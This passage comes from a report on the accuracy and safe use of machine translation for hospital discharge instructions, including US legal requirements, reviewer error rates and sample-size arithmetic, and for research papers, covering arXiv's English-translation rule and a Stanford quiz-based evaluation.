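These percentages are rough because each group was small, but the overall result is poor for a professional check. Translators often missed errors that left the sentence grammatical and plausible. Briva-Iglesias lists mistranslations hidden by fluent output as one of the field's main pitfalls. These results fit that concern, although Sarti and colleagues did not compare fluent drafts with clumsy ones.

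Translators often left highlighted errors uncorrected. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, and translators fixed 60% of them. Both automatic methods flagged the missing negation in both languages, but only five of the 12 translators who saw those highlights restored it. Many highlights marked correct text, and some translators said they began to ignore the highlights. Two-thirds of those who worked with highlights were slower on the biomedical texts than when they worked without them.

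The drafts came from an open model that makes many ordinary mistakes, which may have distracted the translators, and the editing tool had no spellchecker or glossary. A medical translator correcting a 75-word discharge sheet might do better, but nobody has published a similar test on discharge sheets, and a hospital has no good reason to assume its reviewers catch everything.

Subject knowledge also affects what a reviewer notices. Minder and colleagues had two groups correct French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in that field, whom the team encouraged to correct abstracts of their own papers, and the other was four translation teachers, students and others from the translation field. On 24 texts that both groups corrected, the translators left 131 of 358 errors untouched (37%) and the researchers left 68 of 353 (19%). The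 researchers were better with technical terms, as one would expect, since they often knew what the abstract was supposed to say. But the translators' versions stayed closer to the meaning of the source, and omissions were among the researchers' five most common errors.

The study had four translators, too few to establish how large the difference is. It does support having a translator check difficult medical texts for completeness and a clinician who reads the language check the terms and doses. Both checks are needed because a clinician who knows what the sheet ought to say may read past a missing line, and a translator may accept a drug name or abbreviation that no doctor would use.

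For some languages, a hospital may have neither. Brewster and colleagues chose their six languages partly based on whether they could find translators and evaluators, so languages with few of either are also likely to be missing from the research. Lopez and colleagues suggest that hospitals without their own translators send machine drafts to outside companies for correction instead of ordering translations from scratch, but this works only when the draft is good enough to correct. Without a qualified reviewer, the interpreter-led reading of the English sheet described earlier is safer than an unchecked translation.

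### Getting more from reviewers

A second reading finds many more errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators news translations that someone had already marked for errors. When the marks were a colleague's, the second reader deleted 21% to 25% of them and added new ones equal to 55% to 59% of the original number. The first reader had therefore found little more than half of the errors on the final list. Even people who reviewed their own marks added 30% to 41%, so a second look by the same person is worthwhile if nobody else is available.

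Two reviewers are still less reliable than simple arithmetic suggests. If each caught 44% of critical errors, the rate in Sarti's study, and their misses were independent, two would together catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.44)^2 = 69\%$$

But some errors are hard for everyone. Three of the four wrong acronyms were not fixed by any of the six translators without highlights, so a second translator of the same kind would probably have missed them too. Based on the figures for each error, a pair of translators would fix about 60% of the errors.

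Software and a human reviewer may therefore work better than two human reviewers. A program can easily compare numbers, units and acronyms, which translators often missed, while people are better at judging whether a rephrased sentence means the same thing. It makes sense to run the software first and give the reviewer a list of mismatches to resolve before reading the whole text. The list has to be short, or reviewers will treat it as the translators treated the highlights.

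Reviewers can also trust earlier error marks too much. Riley and colleagues planted false marks on correct words to see whether a second reader would remove them. Readers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in English-to-German ones, and one reader left 79%. Starting from a program's marks still improved the reviews overall and took no longer than starting without them. Because one reviewer can do much worse than the average, a hospital should test its reviewers individually.

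Lopez and colleagues propose occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited, much as hospital software requires doctors to confirm risky drug combinations. They report no test of the idea, and doctors often click past such warnings. Asking about only a few high-risk sentences would probably work better than asking often.

The hospital could also plant errors in practice drafts, as Sarti and colleagues did, and show reviewers which ones they missed. Xiao and colleagues found that museum visitors reconsidered how far they would rely on machine translation after its errors misled them and they saw the mistakes. Professionals may respond differently, but the test would at least measure the share of planted errors each reviewer catches. The planted drafts would need to stay in a separate training system so that none can reach a patient.

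### How many clean texts are enough

The earlier rule of thumb, that $n$ clean texts still allow an error rate of up to about $3/n$, comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is $p$ and the texts are independent, the chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

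If a reviewer finds no harmful errors in 100 texts, the number that Carreras Tartak and colleagues tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 2.95%, or about one sheet in 34. At that rate, an emergency department that sends home 5,000 Spanish-speaking patients a year could be giving harmful instructions to nearly 150 of them. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 texts without a harmful error.

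The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every harmful error. If they catch only a share $s$ of them, the limit is about $1/s$ times as high. In the Russian study described earlier, one expert linguist marked 65% of the severe errors that another had marked, so 0.65 is a reasonable value of $s$ to try.

| Clean texts | Highest plausible error rate | If reviewers catch 65% of harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
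| 20 | 13.9% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 460 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

If graders catch 44% of errors, the rate in Sarti's study, they would need to check about 680 texts and find no harmful errors to show that fewer than 1% of texts contain one. Graders who are looking for errors probably catch more than editors working through a long draft, so fewer texts may be enough. Studies of 20 texts, like Ray's and Brewster's, are still too small to show that harmful errors are rare, however good the average scores are.

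The texts also have to be independent. A template sent to fifty patients counts as one translation, and ten paragraphs from one long letter do not count as ten tests. Random sampling matters too, because a set of short, tidy sheets would make the system look safer than it is. Each language needs its own test. At 7 minutes per text, the average editing time in Brewster's study, one reviewer would need about 35 hours per language to check 300 texts, and a second reader would double the total.

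A plan that allows one error needs about 470 texts to show a harmful-error rate below 1%, and the hospital has to choose its plan before testing starts. If it adds texts after each failure until the numbers look good, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

The sample should consist of corrected sheets, as patients would receive them, because the risk depends partly on how many errors the hospital's own reviewers catch. A separate sample of uncorrected drafts shows whether the machine is saving the translators any work. Lopez and colleagues recommend grading samples periodically with MQM once a system is in use. Twenty-five sheets a month in one language make 300 a year, enough to support the 1% limit if all are graded clean and the graders miss nothing.

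## Rules and safeguards before a translation reaches patients

A federal rule requires US hospitals to have a qualified translator review nearly all machine-translated discharge sheets. The rule has so far remained in force through a court case and a change of government policy. It is little help when no translator is available and the patient is about to go home. Researchers have proposed several safeguards for that situation but have tested few of them on patients.

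### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programs, including by national origin. It applies to any provider that receives federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the regulations for it, and eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201) covers language.

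Language help must be free, accurate and timely. If a hospital uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when any one of these is true:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A change to a warfarin dose meets the second condition, and "hold the kidney medicine" meets both the second and the third. A notice about holiday opening hours probably meets none. The conditions apply to the text, not the type of document, so one line about a dose brings the whole page under the rule. Lopez and colleagues describe Section 1557 as requiring human review of all machine translations. That is broader than the rule's wording, though the difference is small for discharge sheets.

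The reviewer must be more than bilingual. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter to providers, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a qualified translator has demonstrated proficiency in writing both languages and translates "without changes, omissions, or additions". A bilingual nurse who believes they know Spanish well therefore cannot approve a medicine sheet unless they have shown that they meet this standard. The letter also notes that someone who can hold a conversation in English may still be unable to read it.

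The rule sets no standard for the review itself, so the translators in Sarti's experiment would have satisfied it even though they fixed fewer than half of the planted errors when they worked without highlights. Lopez and colleagues want HHS to add acceptable error rates, minimum requirements for any LLM that a hospital uses, and a clear statement of when software may translate without a reviewer.

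The rule also has no emergency exception for machine translation. Its emergency provisions concern people who interpret without being qualified. The 2024 letter gives the example of a paramedic who has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help. The paramedic may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, and a qualified translator must check the output "as soon as practicable". The letter is guidance and says that it does not bind the public.

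The letter also exempts text from review if it is not critical, does not need accuracy, or has no technical language, but the rule requires all three to be true. A hospital should follow the rule. For exempt text, the letter advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

### Status and enforcement in late 2026

An earlier version of the HHS policy already accepted automated translation of documents only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited it, as Slator reported. When HHS proposed the current wording in 2022, it said that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for real use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. HHS made that proposal before ChatGPT was released, and the evidence has changed a great deal since, at least for Spanish.

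The rule took effect in July 2024, and providers had until July 2025 to fully implement its language provisions. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on national origin. As of 20 July 2026, Section 92.201 and its review requirement were still in the federal code.

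Three days later, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact is harm to a group from a policy that is not intended to harm it, such as giving every patient an English sheet. The change therefore removes one of the older grounds for complaint. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, notes that it affects only Title VI. Section 92.201 states the duty directly, so a patient who relies on it should not need to prove intent or unequal effect, though a hospital might still argue otherwise in court.

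The 2025 executive order that made English the official language has also caused some confusion. It repealed a 2000 order on access to federal services, and KFF Health News' *Language Service Cutbacks Raise Fear of Medical Errors, Misdiagnoses, Deaths* reports that some federal agencies have since cut language services. But the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the order and the Justice Department's memo on it apply only to federal agencies. Hospitals that receive federal money have the same obligations as before.

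It is harder to tell how strictly anyone will enforce these rules. In September 2026, HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the emergency care of a deaf patient. The office is evidently still pursuing communication failures, but that was a disability case, so it is weak evidence of how the office would treat an unreviewed Vietnamese sheet. When it judges a hospital's compliance with section 92.201, the office gives substantial weight to how important the communication was and also considers the hospital's written procedures. A hospital with no written procedure for nights and weekends therefore has a weaker case for compliance. The office's *Notice of Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents* rescinds several of its documents, so a hospital should confirm that the 2024 letter is still in effect before relying on its emergency allowance.

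### Ireland

Irish hospitals face the same pressure. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day, and is looking for a technological alternative, according to the Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters* (2026). Most of this work is spoken, and the test by Feinberg and colleagues showed that speech is harder than text for software to translate.

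In July 2026 the Health Information and Quality Authority, Ireland's health regulator, published the country's first national guidance on the safe use of AI in health and social care. The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026) led with the danger that staff lose skills they no longer practise. This is a concern for translation because a reviewer who only corrects fluent drafts may get worse at noticing omissions.

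Emerson (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Lost in translation*, a newspaper column on healthcare in Northern Ireland, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The hospital studies suggest that the language and the text matter more than the place.

### Releasing a translation without review

People who favor releasing unreviewed translations point out how few patients get translated instructions now. In the New England sample, only 8% of patients who preferred another language had instructions in it. Lopez and colleagues report that such patients return to emergency departments and are readmitted more often than English speakers. Language assistance is associated with fewer medical errors and misdiagnoses, and Kokorelias and colleagues found that even imperfect AI translation often reassures patients. The law requires help to be timely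 as well as accurate, and even a perfect translation fails that requirement if it arrives three days after the patient goes home. If the hospital withholds its own machine translation, many patients will photograph the English sheet and run it through a free app, without anyone at the hospital having chosen the tool or edited the English.

This is a strong argument, but the evidence of benefit is for language help in general, not unreviewed machine translation. Reassurance is also a doubtful benefit if the sheet is wrong.

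The argument against release is that patients can't see the errors. Patients who receive an English sheet know that they can't read it, and may ask a pharmacist or a relative. With a fluent translation under the hospital's name, they have no apparent reason to ask. If the translation causes harm, Kokorelias and colleagues note, it is unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the software company is responsible. Software also tends to be worst at translating the languages in which patients most often get nothing, so the people with the most to gain from release also face the greatest danger from it.

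A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let $h_0$ be the chance that a patient without a translation makes a harmful mistake, $h_1$ the chance with a correct translation, and $h_2$ the chance with a translation that is wrong on a point that matters. If $e$ is the probability that the translation is wrong in that way, release lowers the risk when

$$(1-e)\,h_1 + e\,h_2 < h_0 \quad \text{so} \quad e < \frac{h_0 - h_1}{h_2 - h_1}$$

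Nobody has measured these chances, so suppose they are 40% with only the English sheet, 10% with a correct translation and 90% with a wrong one. Releasing the translations then helps if fewer than 37.5% of them are wrong. In the Seattle counts, 24% of the Spanish sheets were flawed, as were more than 80% in each of the other three languages, so only Spanish passes. Suppose also that an interpreter goes through the English sheet by phone, which cuts the 40% chance to 15%. The limit then falls to about 6%, which Spanish also exceeds.

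The Seattle system is older than today's LLMs, and not every clinically significant error would mislead a patient, so the exact percentages matter much less than what the patient would otherwise receive. The case for releasing unreviewed translations assumes that the patient would otherwise have only an English sheet. A hospital with a working interpreter line has little reason to hand out unreviewed text about medicines, but a hospital without one has a much better case for doing so, at least in Spanish.

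### Proposed safeguards

Kokorelias and colleagues propose three levels of risk, from scheduling notices up to consent discussions. Staff should record which tool and language they used, and switch to an interpreter whenever they are unsure that the patient has understood. The researchers work in Canada, and a US hospital that copied the middle level would probably break the law. That level lets a clinician or other staff member verify routine discharge instructions, with a bilingual check only where feasible, but section 92.201 requires a qualified translator for most such instructions. The scheme has not been tested in a trial.

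*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) suggests a stricter rule, in which clinicians decide before a test which failures are critical, and any system that commits one stays out of use, however high its average score. In the paper's imaginary example, a system misses a warning sign in a Somali-speaking patient recovering from surgery. Hussein is writing about voice assistants and calls the framework untested, but the principle also suits written translation, where averages can easily hide single errors.

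Choosing how many critical errors to allow is hard. If the limit is zero in 300 sheets, a system that makes a critical error in one sheet out of 200 will fail the test about 78% of the time, which seems right, but a system that makes one in 1,000 will still fail about 26% of the time. "Critical" also has to mean something narrower than "clinically significant", since the Seattle graders found clinically significant errors in many professional translations too.

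Labels are the cheapest safeguard, but research on them is mostly about helping clinicians decide whether to use a translation. Mehandru and colleagues gave theirs to physicians, who could refuse to hand a translation over. Patients who already have the sheet don't have that choice, and "This translation may contain errors" would worry them without identifying which line to doubt. A label that includes an action, such as "Call this number before you stop or start a medicine", is probably better. A human translator can prepare it once per language.

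Kokorelias and colleagues, like Taira's team, want clinicians to ask patients to explain the instructions back. This can catch translation errors as well as misunderstandings, because a patient whose sheet has "every two days" in place of "twice a day" will repeat the mistake. It catches translation errors only if the patient answers from the sheet, not from what someone has just told them. It also requires an interpreter so the clinician can understand the answer. Translating the answer with the same software has the same problems as back-translation.

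Anyaegbuna and colleagues, the Stanford group behind the round-trip tests, propose approving translation tools based on how well patients understand the translations. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes their February 2026 proposal. Patients would read translated instructions and identify the safe action, and a tool would pass if they did no worse than patients who read a certified human translation. The standard would be stricter for instructions where a mistake could be life-threatening. For rarer languages, independent bodies would run the tests before anyone used the tool, and a public register would stop developers from reporting only good results. For well-studied pairs such as English to Spanish, hospitals would mainly monitor performance over time.

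This is the best of the proposals, because scoring the answers against the English catches wrong translations and incomprehensible ones together. Simply asking patients whether they understood would miss the first kind. The group's own round-trip study, posted a month later, measured similarity between texts and so does not meet the standard. The obstacle is size. Suppose 85% of patients answer correctly with either version, and the hospital will accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points. For a 5% chance of approving a tool that is exactly that much worse, and an 80% chance of approving one that is just as good, each group needs

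$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 630$$

patients. A hospital that discharges 200 Haitian Creole speakers a year would need more than six years to fill both groups. With a limit of 2 points for dangerous instructions, each group grows to about 3,900. Only a network of hospitals could do this for a small language, which is a good argument for the shared register.

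Two further measures cost almost nothing: attaching the English original and giving a telephone number for reporting errors. If the original has the same line numbers as the translation, a pharmacist or the next emergency department the patient visits can check a suspicious line against it. Patients will report few errors because they can't see them, but pharmacists, interpreters and bilingual relatives are more likely to notice. Lopez and colleagues recommend detailed logs for auditing, and these let a hospital find everyone who received a faulty template. The most useful reports may come from translators who check every unreviewed sheet after it has gone out, so that the hospital learns its real error rate and can telephone the patients affected.

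### A medication change at 2 a.m.

A Vietnamese-speaking man is ready to leave an emergency department at 2 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December. He takes warfarin every evening, and a blood test shows too much of it in his blood. The physician has typed: "Hold warfarin x2 days, recheck INR Thurs, resume per clinic." (INR measures how slowly the blood clots.) No Vietnamese translator is on duty until 8 a.m., but the hospital has a telephone interpreter service and an approved LLM.

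The LLM could produce a Vietnamese sheet in seconds, and it would probably be right. But accuracy is plainly essential here, so the rule requires review. The letter's emergency allowance is a poor fit, because other language help is available. The machine translation should stay in the building for now, and staff can do the following:

1. Rewrite the English. "Do not take warfarin on Tuesday 8 December or Wednesday 9 December. Come to the clinic for a blood test on Thursday 10 December at 9 a.m. The clinic will tell you when to start warfarin again and how much to take." The dates matter, because "tonight" is ambiguous at 2 a.m.
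2. Print the hospital's professionally translated Vietnamese sheet on signs of bleeding, if it has one.
3. Call a qualified interpreter, who reads the new text aloud in Vietnamese while the man writes it down in his own words. He then reads his notes back, and the interpreter corrects them.
4. Ask him, through the interpreter, what he will do on Tuesday evening, on Wednesday evening and on Thursday morning, and what would make him come back sooner.
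5. Check that the name on his bottle matches the name on the sheet, and cross out the two dates on a calendar for him.
6. Confirm his telephone number, attach the English, and send the text and the machine draft to the translator's queue.

He goes home with notes in Vietnamese that a qualified person has heard and corrected. His first change is to skip Tuesday evening's tablet, about 16 hours after he leaves. If the translator starts at 8 a.m., correcting a text this short should take minutes, and the hospital can send him the finished sheet before lunch. The review is therefore due before the first dose that the change affects, rather than before discharge. If he had needed a new medicine at once, a nurse could have given him the first dose before he left, and the review would have been due before the second.

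The decision is harder if the interpreter line is down. His 12-year-old daughter may interpret only in an emergency that involves an imminent threat, while staff look for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm what she said. Nearly the same restriction applies to an untrained adult relative. Keeping him until morning is the safest choice if there is a bed and he agrees to stay. If he insists on leaving, the machine translation is a defensible last resort. Staff should use the approved tool, because pasting his notes into a public chatbot could expose his medical record. Stanford's hospital system, for example, uses OpenAI's models through a private connection it controls. Staff should back-translate the three sentences with a different model and compare the drug, the dates and each "not" with the original. They should also label the sheet as unreviewed, have the translator check it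 at 8 a.m., and have an interpreter call him before the evening.

Giving a patient an unreviewed sheet as a last resort is much less risky for a Spanish speaker than for a Somali speaker. In Somali, the sheet could easily be worse than the calendar with two crosses on it, so staff should give the patient the calendar and the English version, then keep trying to reach an interpreter before the evening dose.

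## Reading and publishing research through machine translation

US hospitals need a qualified translator to approve most of the machine translations they give to patients, but researchers face no such rule. Since February 2026 the preprint server arXiv has required a full English version of every paper, and it relies on authors to check their own translations. People who translate a foreign-language paper to read it often can't check the translation at all. In the most thorough test of translated journal articles so far, LLM translations kept nearly all the facts covered by a quiz. But the quiz could miss a lot, since one model's translations scored almost as well as the best even though more than a fifth of them had lost an equation, a table or a formula.

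### Three uses in research

*Science Across Languages* (Kleidermacher and Zou, 2026) cites estimates that around 98% of peer-reviewed articles are in English, the first language of about 7% of people. Some researchers who struggle to write in English draft a paper in their own language, run it through a machine translator and edit the result. Others want to read work that never appeared in English. The website ChinaXiv Translations uses the LLM DeepSeek V3.2-Exp to translate new papers from ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server, into English every night, according to its *Help & FAQ*. The software leaves equations unchanged. The site advises readers to check important information against the Chinese original, but few of the people who need the translation can do that.

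A third use is in systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and combine their results. Review teams use machine translation to extract numbers from trials in languages nobody on the team reads.

A paper's author is the best placed of the three to check a translation because the author knows what every sentence is supposed to mean, and the arXiv rule depends on that knowledge.

### The arXiv rule

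arXiv is a free server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers, usually before peer review. Until this year a paper could be in any language if it had an English abstract. Since 11 February 2026, authors who submit a paper in another language have had to include an English translation of the whole text. About 1% of submissions are not in English. Authors do not have to pay for a professional, because arXiv accepts automated translations "as long as their content is faithful to the original paper", according to the announcement that Slator quotes.

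Feder (2026) reports in Physics Today that Ralph Wijers, the astrophysicist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave two reasons for the change. Moderators can't judge whether a paper is suitable if they can't read it, and papers in English reach more people. The editorial board had discussed the change for several years. Wijers said the growth in submissions and the arrival of good enough free translation software triggered it. Submissions have kept growing, and arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, as Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

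About 300 volunteer moderators screen these papers. They decide only whether each is a genuine scientific paper that an editor might send to a referee, and don't review it as a journal would. Wijers used to spend about 30 seconds on each, and at that pace September's submissions would take about 340 hours. If 1% of them, about 400 papers, were still in other languages, spending two hours comparing each with its translation would take another 800 hours. Only moderators who read both languages could do this, and arXiv changed the rule because it doesn't have enough of them.

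The checking therefore falls to the author. According to Magron, HAL, a French repository that forwards papers to arXiv, makes sure that a French paper comes with a translation before passing it on. Magron mentions no check of the translation's accuracy. In a Nature story that Slashdot quotes, Wijers tells authors to verify AI translations, which arXiv has found "good but not good enough". The same story cites a 2025 ranking of 20 LLMs on translation between Chinese and English. GPT-5 scored nearly 77, human experts scored 80, and most of the other models, including GPT-4o, scored under 60. Models have improved since then, but many authors probably use whatever is free.

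arXiv can punish carelessness. Authors who post unchecked LLM output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This would expose someone who pasted in a translation without reading it. A translation that has lost a "not" contains no such evidence.

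### Objections and replies

The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, many from French mathematicians, which arXiv's administrators call a record. Some said the rule treats other languages as second-class and adds another barrier to taking part in science. Several said they might stop using arXiv, while others offered to moderate papers in their own languages. One argued that people will read an important article in any language. A 2005 paper in French on algebraic geometry, for example, has more than 1,200 citations, but a famous paper is weak evidence about how many people read an ordinary one.

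Word-for-word translation can also introduce errors into mathematics. In French mathematical writing, *positif* usually includes zero, while in English "positive" usually excludes it. Translating *positif* as "positive" can therefore turn a proof that a quantity is at least zero into a claim that it is greater than zero, which may be false. The error is easy to miss because the numbers are unchanged and the sentence still reads well. A good model may know the convention, but only someone who understands the proof can confirm that the model applied it every time.

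Several commenters asked why moderators could not translate the papers themselves. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's science advisory council, replied that authors should keep control over how their work appears. This seems right to me only in the sense that an author can catch the error with *positif*, which a moderator with 30 seconds cannot.

The same reasoning applies to a Slashdot reader's question about why authors should translate their papers if the software is good enough for readers to use. An author can check one translation for everybody, whereas readers who each translate the paper would get slightly different versions that nobody has checked. The argument fails when the author doesn't check the translation or doesn't read English well enough to do so. Wijers's answer to the second problem is that leading scientists everywhere must be able to read English, but that is little evidence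 that students and researchers outside the leading groups can.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says the aim is to receive more foreign-language papers, since moderators can now judge them from the translation. Jean-Pierre Bourguignon, a former president of the European Research Council, doubts that the rule will make arXiv more international. Wijers doesn't expect it to be permanent. arXiv will revisit it in a couple of years, and in about five years the site might be able to translate papers on the spot.

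SSRN, another large preprint server, went further. According to its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, it has refused all non-English submissions since 1 December 2025, even those with an English title or abstract. It attributes the policy to rising volume and problems with research integrity, and it offers no translation service. An author who writes in Spanish has to submit an English paper or go elsewhere. Readers on arXiv can check a doubtful sentence when the original is kept beside the translation, but readers on SSRN may never learn that there was an original.

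### The Stanford quiz

Kleidermacher and Zou, at Stanford, wanted a method that journals could apply to finished articles. Publishers store articles in JATS, a format that marks every paragraph, table and equation with tags. GPT-4o translated articles in this format about five paragraphs at a time, with the whole original article in the prompt for context. It sometimes cut translations short when given larger pieces.

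Kleidermacher and Zou's 2025 version of *Science Across Languages* reports that some text containing "<" or ">" was cut off. They don't explain why, but the same characters open and close markup tags, so the model may have mistaken part of "p < 0.05" for a tag. These signs are common in results sections. Adding "Do not cut sentences short and include all symbols" to the prompt solved the problem, and the 2025 version reports no cut-off text in 348 translations. The published version covers 408 translations and reports two with cut-off text and six with misplaced elements.

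Kleidermacher and Zou tested accuracy by having GPT-4o write 50 multiple-choice questions about each English article. In a separate session, the model read a translation of the article and answered the questions, which it had also translated. Every question included "I don't know" as an option. To keep the model from answering from memory, they used only articles for which it chose that option on every question when it had not seen the text. They ran the quiz on six articles, from cardiology to quantum optics, in 28 languages.

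| What the model read | Who answered | Language of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | GPT-4o | English | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o translations | GPT-4o | Same as the translation | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o translations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same as the translation | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o translations | GPT-4o | English | 97.2% |
| Google Translate translations | GPT-4o | Same as the translation | 95.8% |

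Average scores ranged from 91.7% for Tamil to 98.0% for Swedish. The translations scored less than 2 percentage points below the English originals, and the gap almost disappeared when the questions stayed in English, so most of it probably came from translating the questions, or from GPT-4o handling the translated questions less well, rather than from the translated articles.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, translated the articles and answered the questions, so the test may have been biased in its favour. Claude could also find the answers in the translations, which partly eases that concern. But if GPT-4o overlooked a caveat when writing the questions, the quiz didn't test whether the caveat survived translation. One question was also faulty. It asked what percentage of patients had lost a symptom after treatment, and none of the five answers was right, because the symptom had gone in every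 patient who had it.

A second experiment exposed a larger weakness in the quiz. Kleidermacher and Zou had three models translate 24 other articles into ten languages, then checked each of the 720 translations for missing equations, tables and formulas.

| Translating model | Translations missing an element | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 240 (1%) | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 53 of 240 (22%) | 94.7% |
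| Qwen 2.5 | 168 of 240 (70%) | 86.6% |

Llama's average score was only 0.8 points below GPT-4o's. Even if the missing elements caused all of that difference, each incomplete translation lost only about 4 points, or two questions in 50. A journal that accepted every translation scoring above 90% would have published many that were missing a table or an equation. Qwen's score was much lower, so the quiz can identify a bad system, but not an individual article with missing elements.

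The quiz is also easier because papers usually state their main finding in the abstract, the results and the discussion, so a model can answer correctly from one of them when another is wrong. A question about a number will not reveal a wrong word beside it. The paper's illustration includes an example from an article on what cats eat. The English gives the *median* adult body mass of the prey species as 45.45 g. The Spanish has *masa corporal media* (average body mass) and omits "adult", while the Chinese has both details right. Cats eat animals of very different sizes, so the median and the average could be far apart, but anyone asked for the figure would still answer 45.45 g.

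All of these translations were out of English. arXiv authors need translation into English, which models usually handle better, and they can use newer models than GPT-4o. The scores therefore probably understate the quality they would get, but the quiz would be just as likely to miss a table left out of the translation.

### What the authors noticed

Fifteen researchers read a GPT-4o translation of one of their own papers in their native language. Fourteen found few or no problems with how it conveyed the information, and 13 thought that colleagues would understand the key ideas. But 13 described the text as unnatural or objected to technical terms.

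Some terms were wrong. "Edge coupling", a way of getting light into an optical chip, became *couplage par bord* in French, where specialists say *couplage par la tranche*. Five of the 15 complained of "overtranslation", where the model translates a term that people in the field leave in English. For example, the "gap" between energy levels became *brecha* (breach) in Spanish, although many Spanish-speaking physicists just say "gap". Two authors found the same term translated inconsistently, probably because the model had processed the article in separate pieces.

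Kleidermacher and Zou then gave GPT-4o a sample paragraph in which an author had kept some terms in English, and asked five of the dissatisfied authors to compare the new output with the old. Three preferred the new output and two wanted everything translated. One suggested putting the English term in brackets after the translated one. This is the safest choice for readers because they can look up the term whichever version the field uses.

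Authors are excellent judges of terminology, but they already know what their paper found, so they can fail to notice a missing sentence. In the French study described earlier, omissions were among the errors researchers most often left uncorrected when they revised translated abstracts.

### Systematic reviews

Many review teams leave out papers in other languages, and Jackson and Kuriyama warn that this could bias the estimated effect of a treatment. Machine translation is the cheap alternative. Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013) ran one of the two direct tests of it, *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*, using ten trials in each of five languages. Fluent speakers extracted the data from the originals, and researchers who didn't know the language extracted them from Google's translations. A later review protocol, *Characteristics of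 Occupational Therapy Interventions to Promote Healthy Aging*, reports that Balk and colleagues advise using Google Translate with caution.

Google then changed to neural translation, and Jackson, Kuriyama and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison for nine languages in *The Accuracy of Google Translate for Abstracting Data From Non-English-Language Trials*. In an interview, *Google Translate Does a Good Job Abstracting Data From Non-English Trials*, Jackson reported over 90% agreement and attributed the differences to human error rather than translation. Reviewers, including the team behind the occupational therapy protocol, still cite the short 2019 letter to justify using Google Translate. The letter is reasonable evidence that people can find the right numbers in a translated trial. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison with a current LLM.

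A review can also go wrong with every number copied correctly. Most reviews give more weight to more precise trials. In the simplest method, a trial's weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{SE^2} \qquad \text{where} \qquad SE = \frac{SD}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for a group of $n$ patients, with $SD$ the standard deviation (how much patients differ) and $SE$ the standard error (how uncertain the average is). Suppose a Chinese trial with 100 patients in each group reports standard errors, and the translation calls them standard deviations. The two terms differ by one character in Chinese. The reviewer divides by $\sqrt{100}$ a second time, the standard error comes out ten times too small, and the trial gets 100 times the weight it should. One mistranslated word could then decide the result of the whole review.

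*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews, most of them from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. About 12% used tools with optional machine-learning features but didn't say whether those features were on. If a review is equally vague about how it translated a trial, readers can't judge the risk of a mistranslated term.

The Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* is a good model of openness about machine translation. The team used Google Translate on parts of some Chinese papers, and a Chinese-speaking member checked a random 10% of the extracted data and found no serious errors. By the 3-in-*n* rule given earlier, finding no errors in a small sample proves little, so a review with little data needs to check more than 10%. The team also used machine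 translation to screen foreign-language abstracts, and acknowledged that a translation error could exclude a study by accident. Nobody looks at an excluded study again, so the checker's sample should also include some abstracts of excluded studies.

### Checks for authors and readers

An author with an hour to check an English translation should first make sure nothing is missing, by counting the equations, tables, figures and references in both versions and then checking the text after every "<" and ">". The author should check the results next, because other people will reuse them. The French examples in the table are invented.

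| What to check | French source | Faulty English |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | *1,5 point* | 15 points |
| Units | *50 µg* | 50 mg |
| Negated findings | *aucune différence significative* (no significant difference) | a significant difference |
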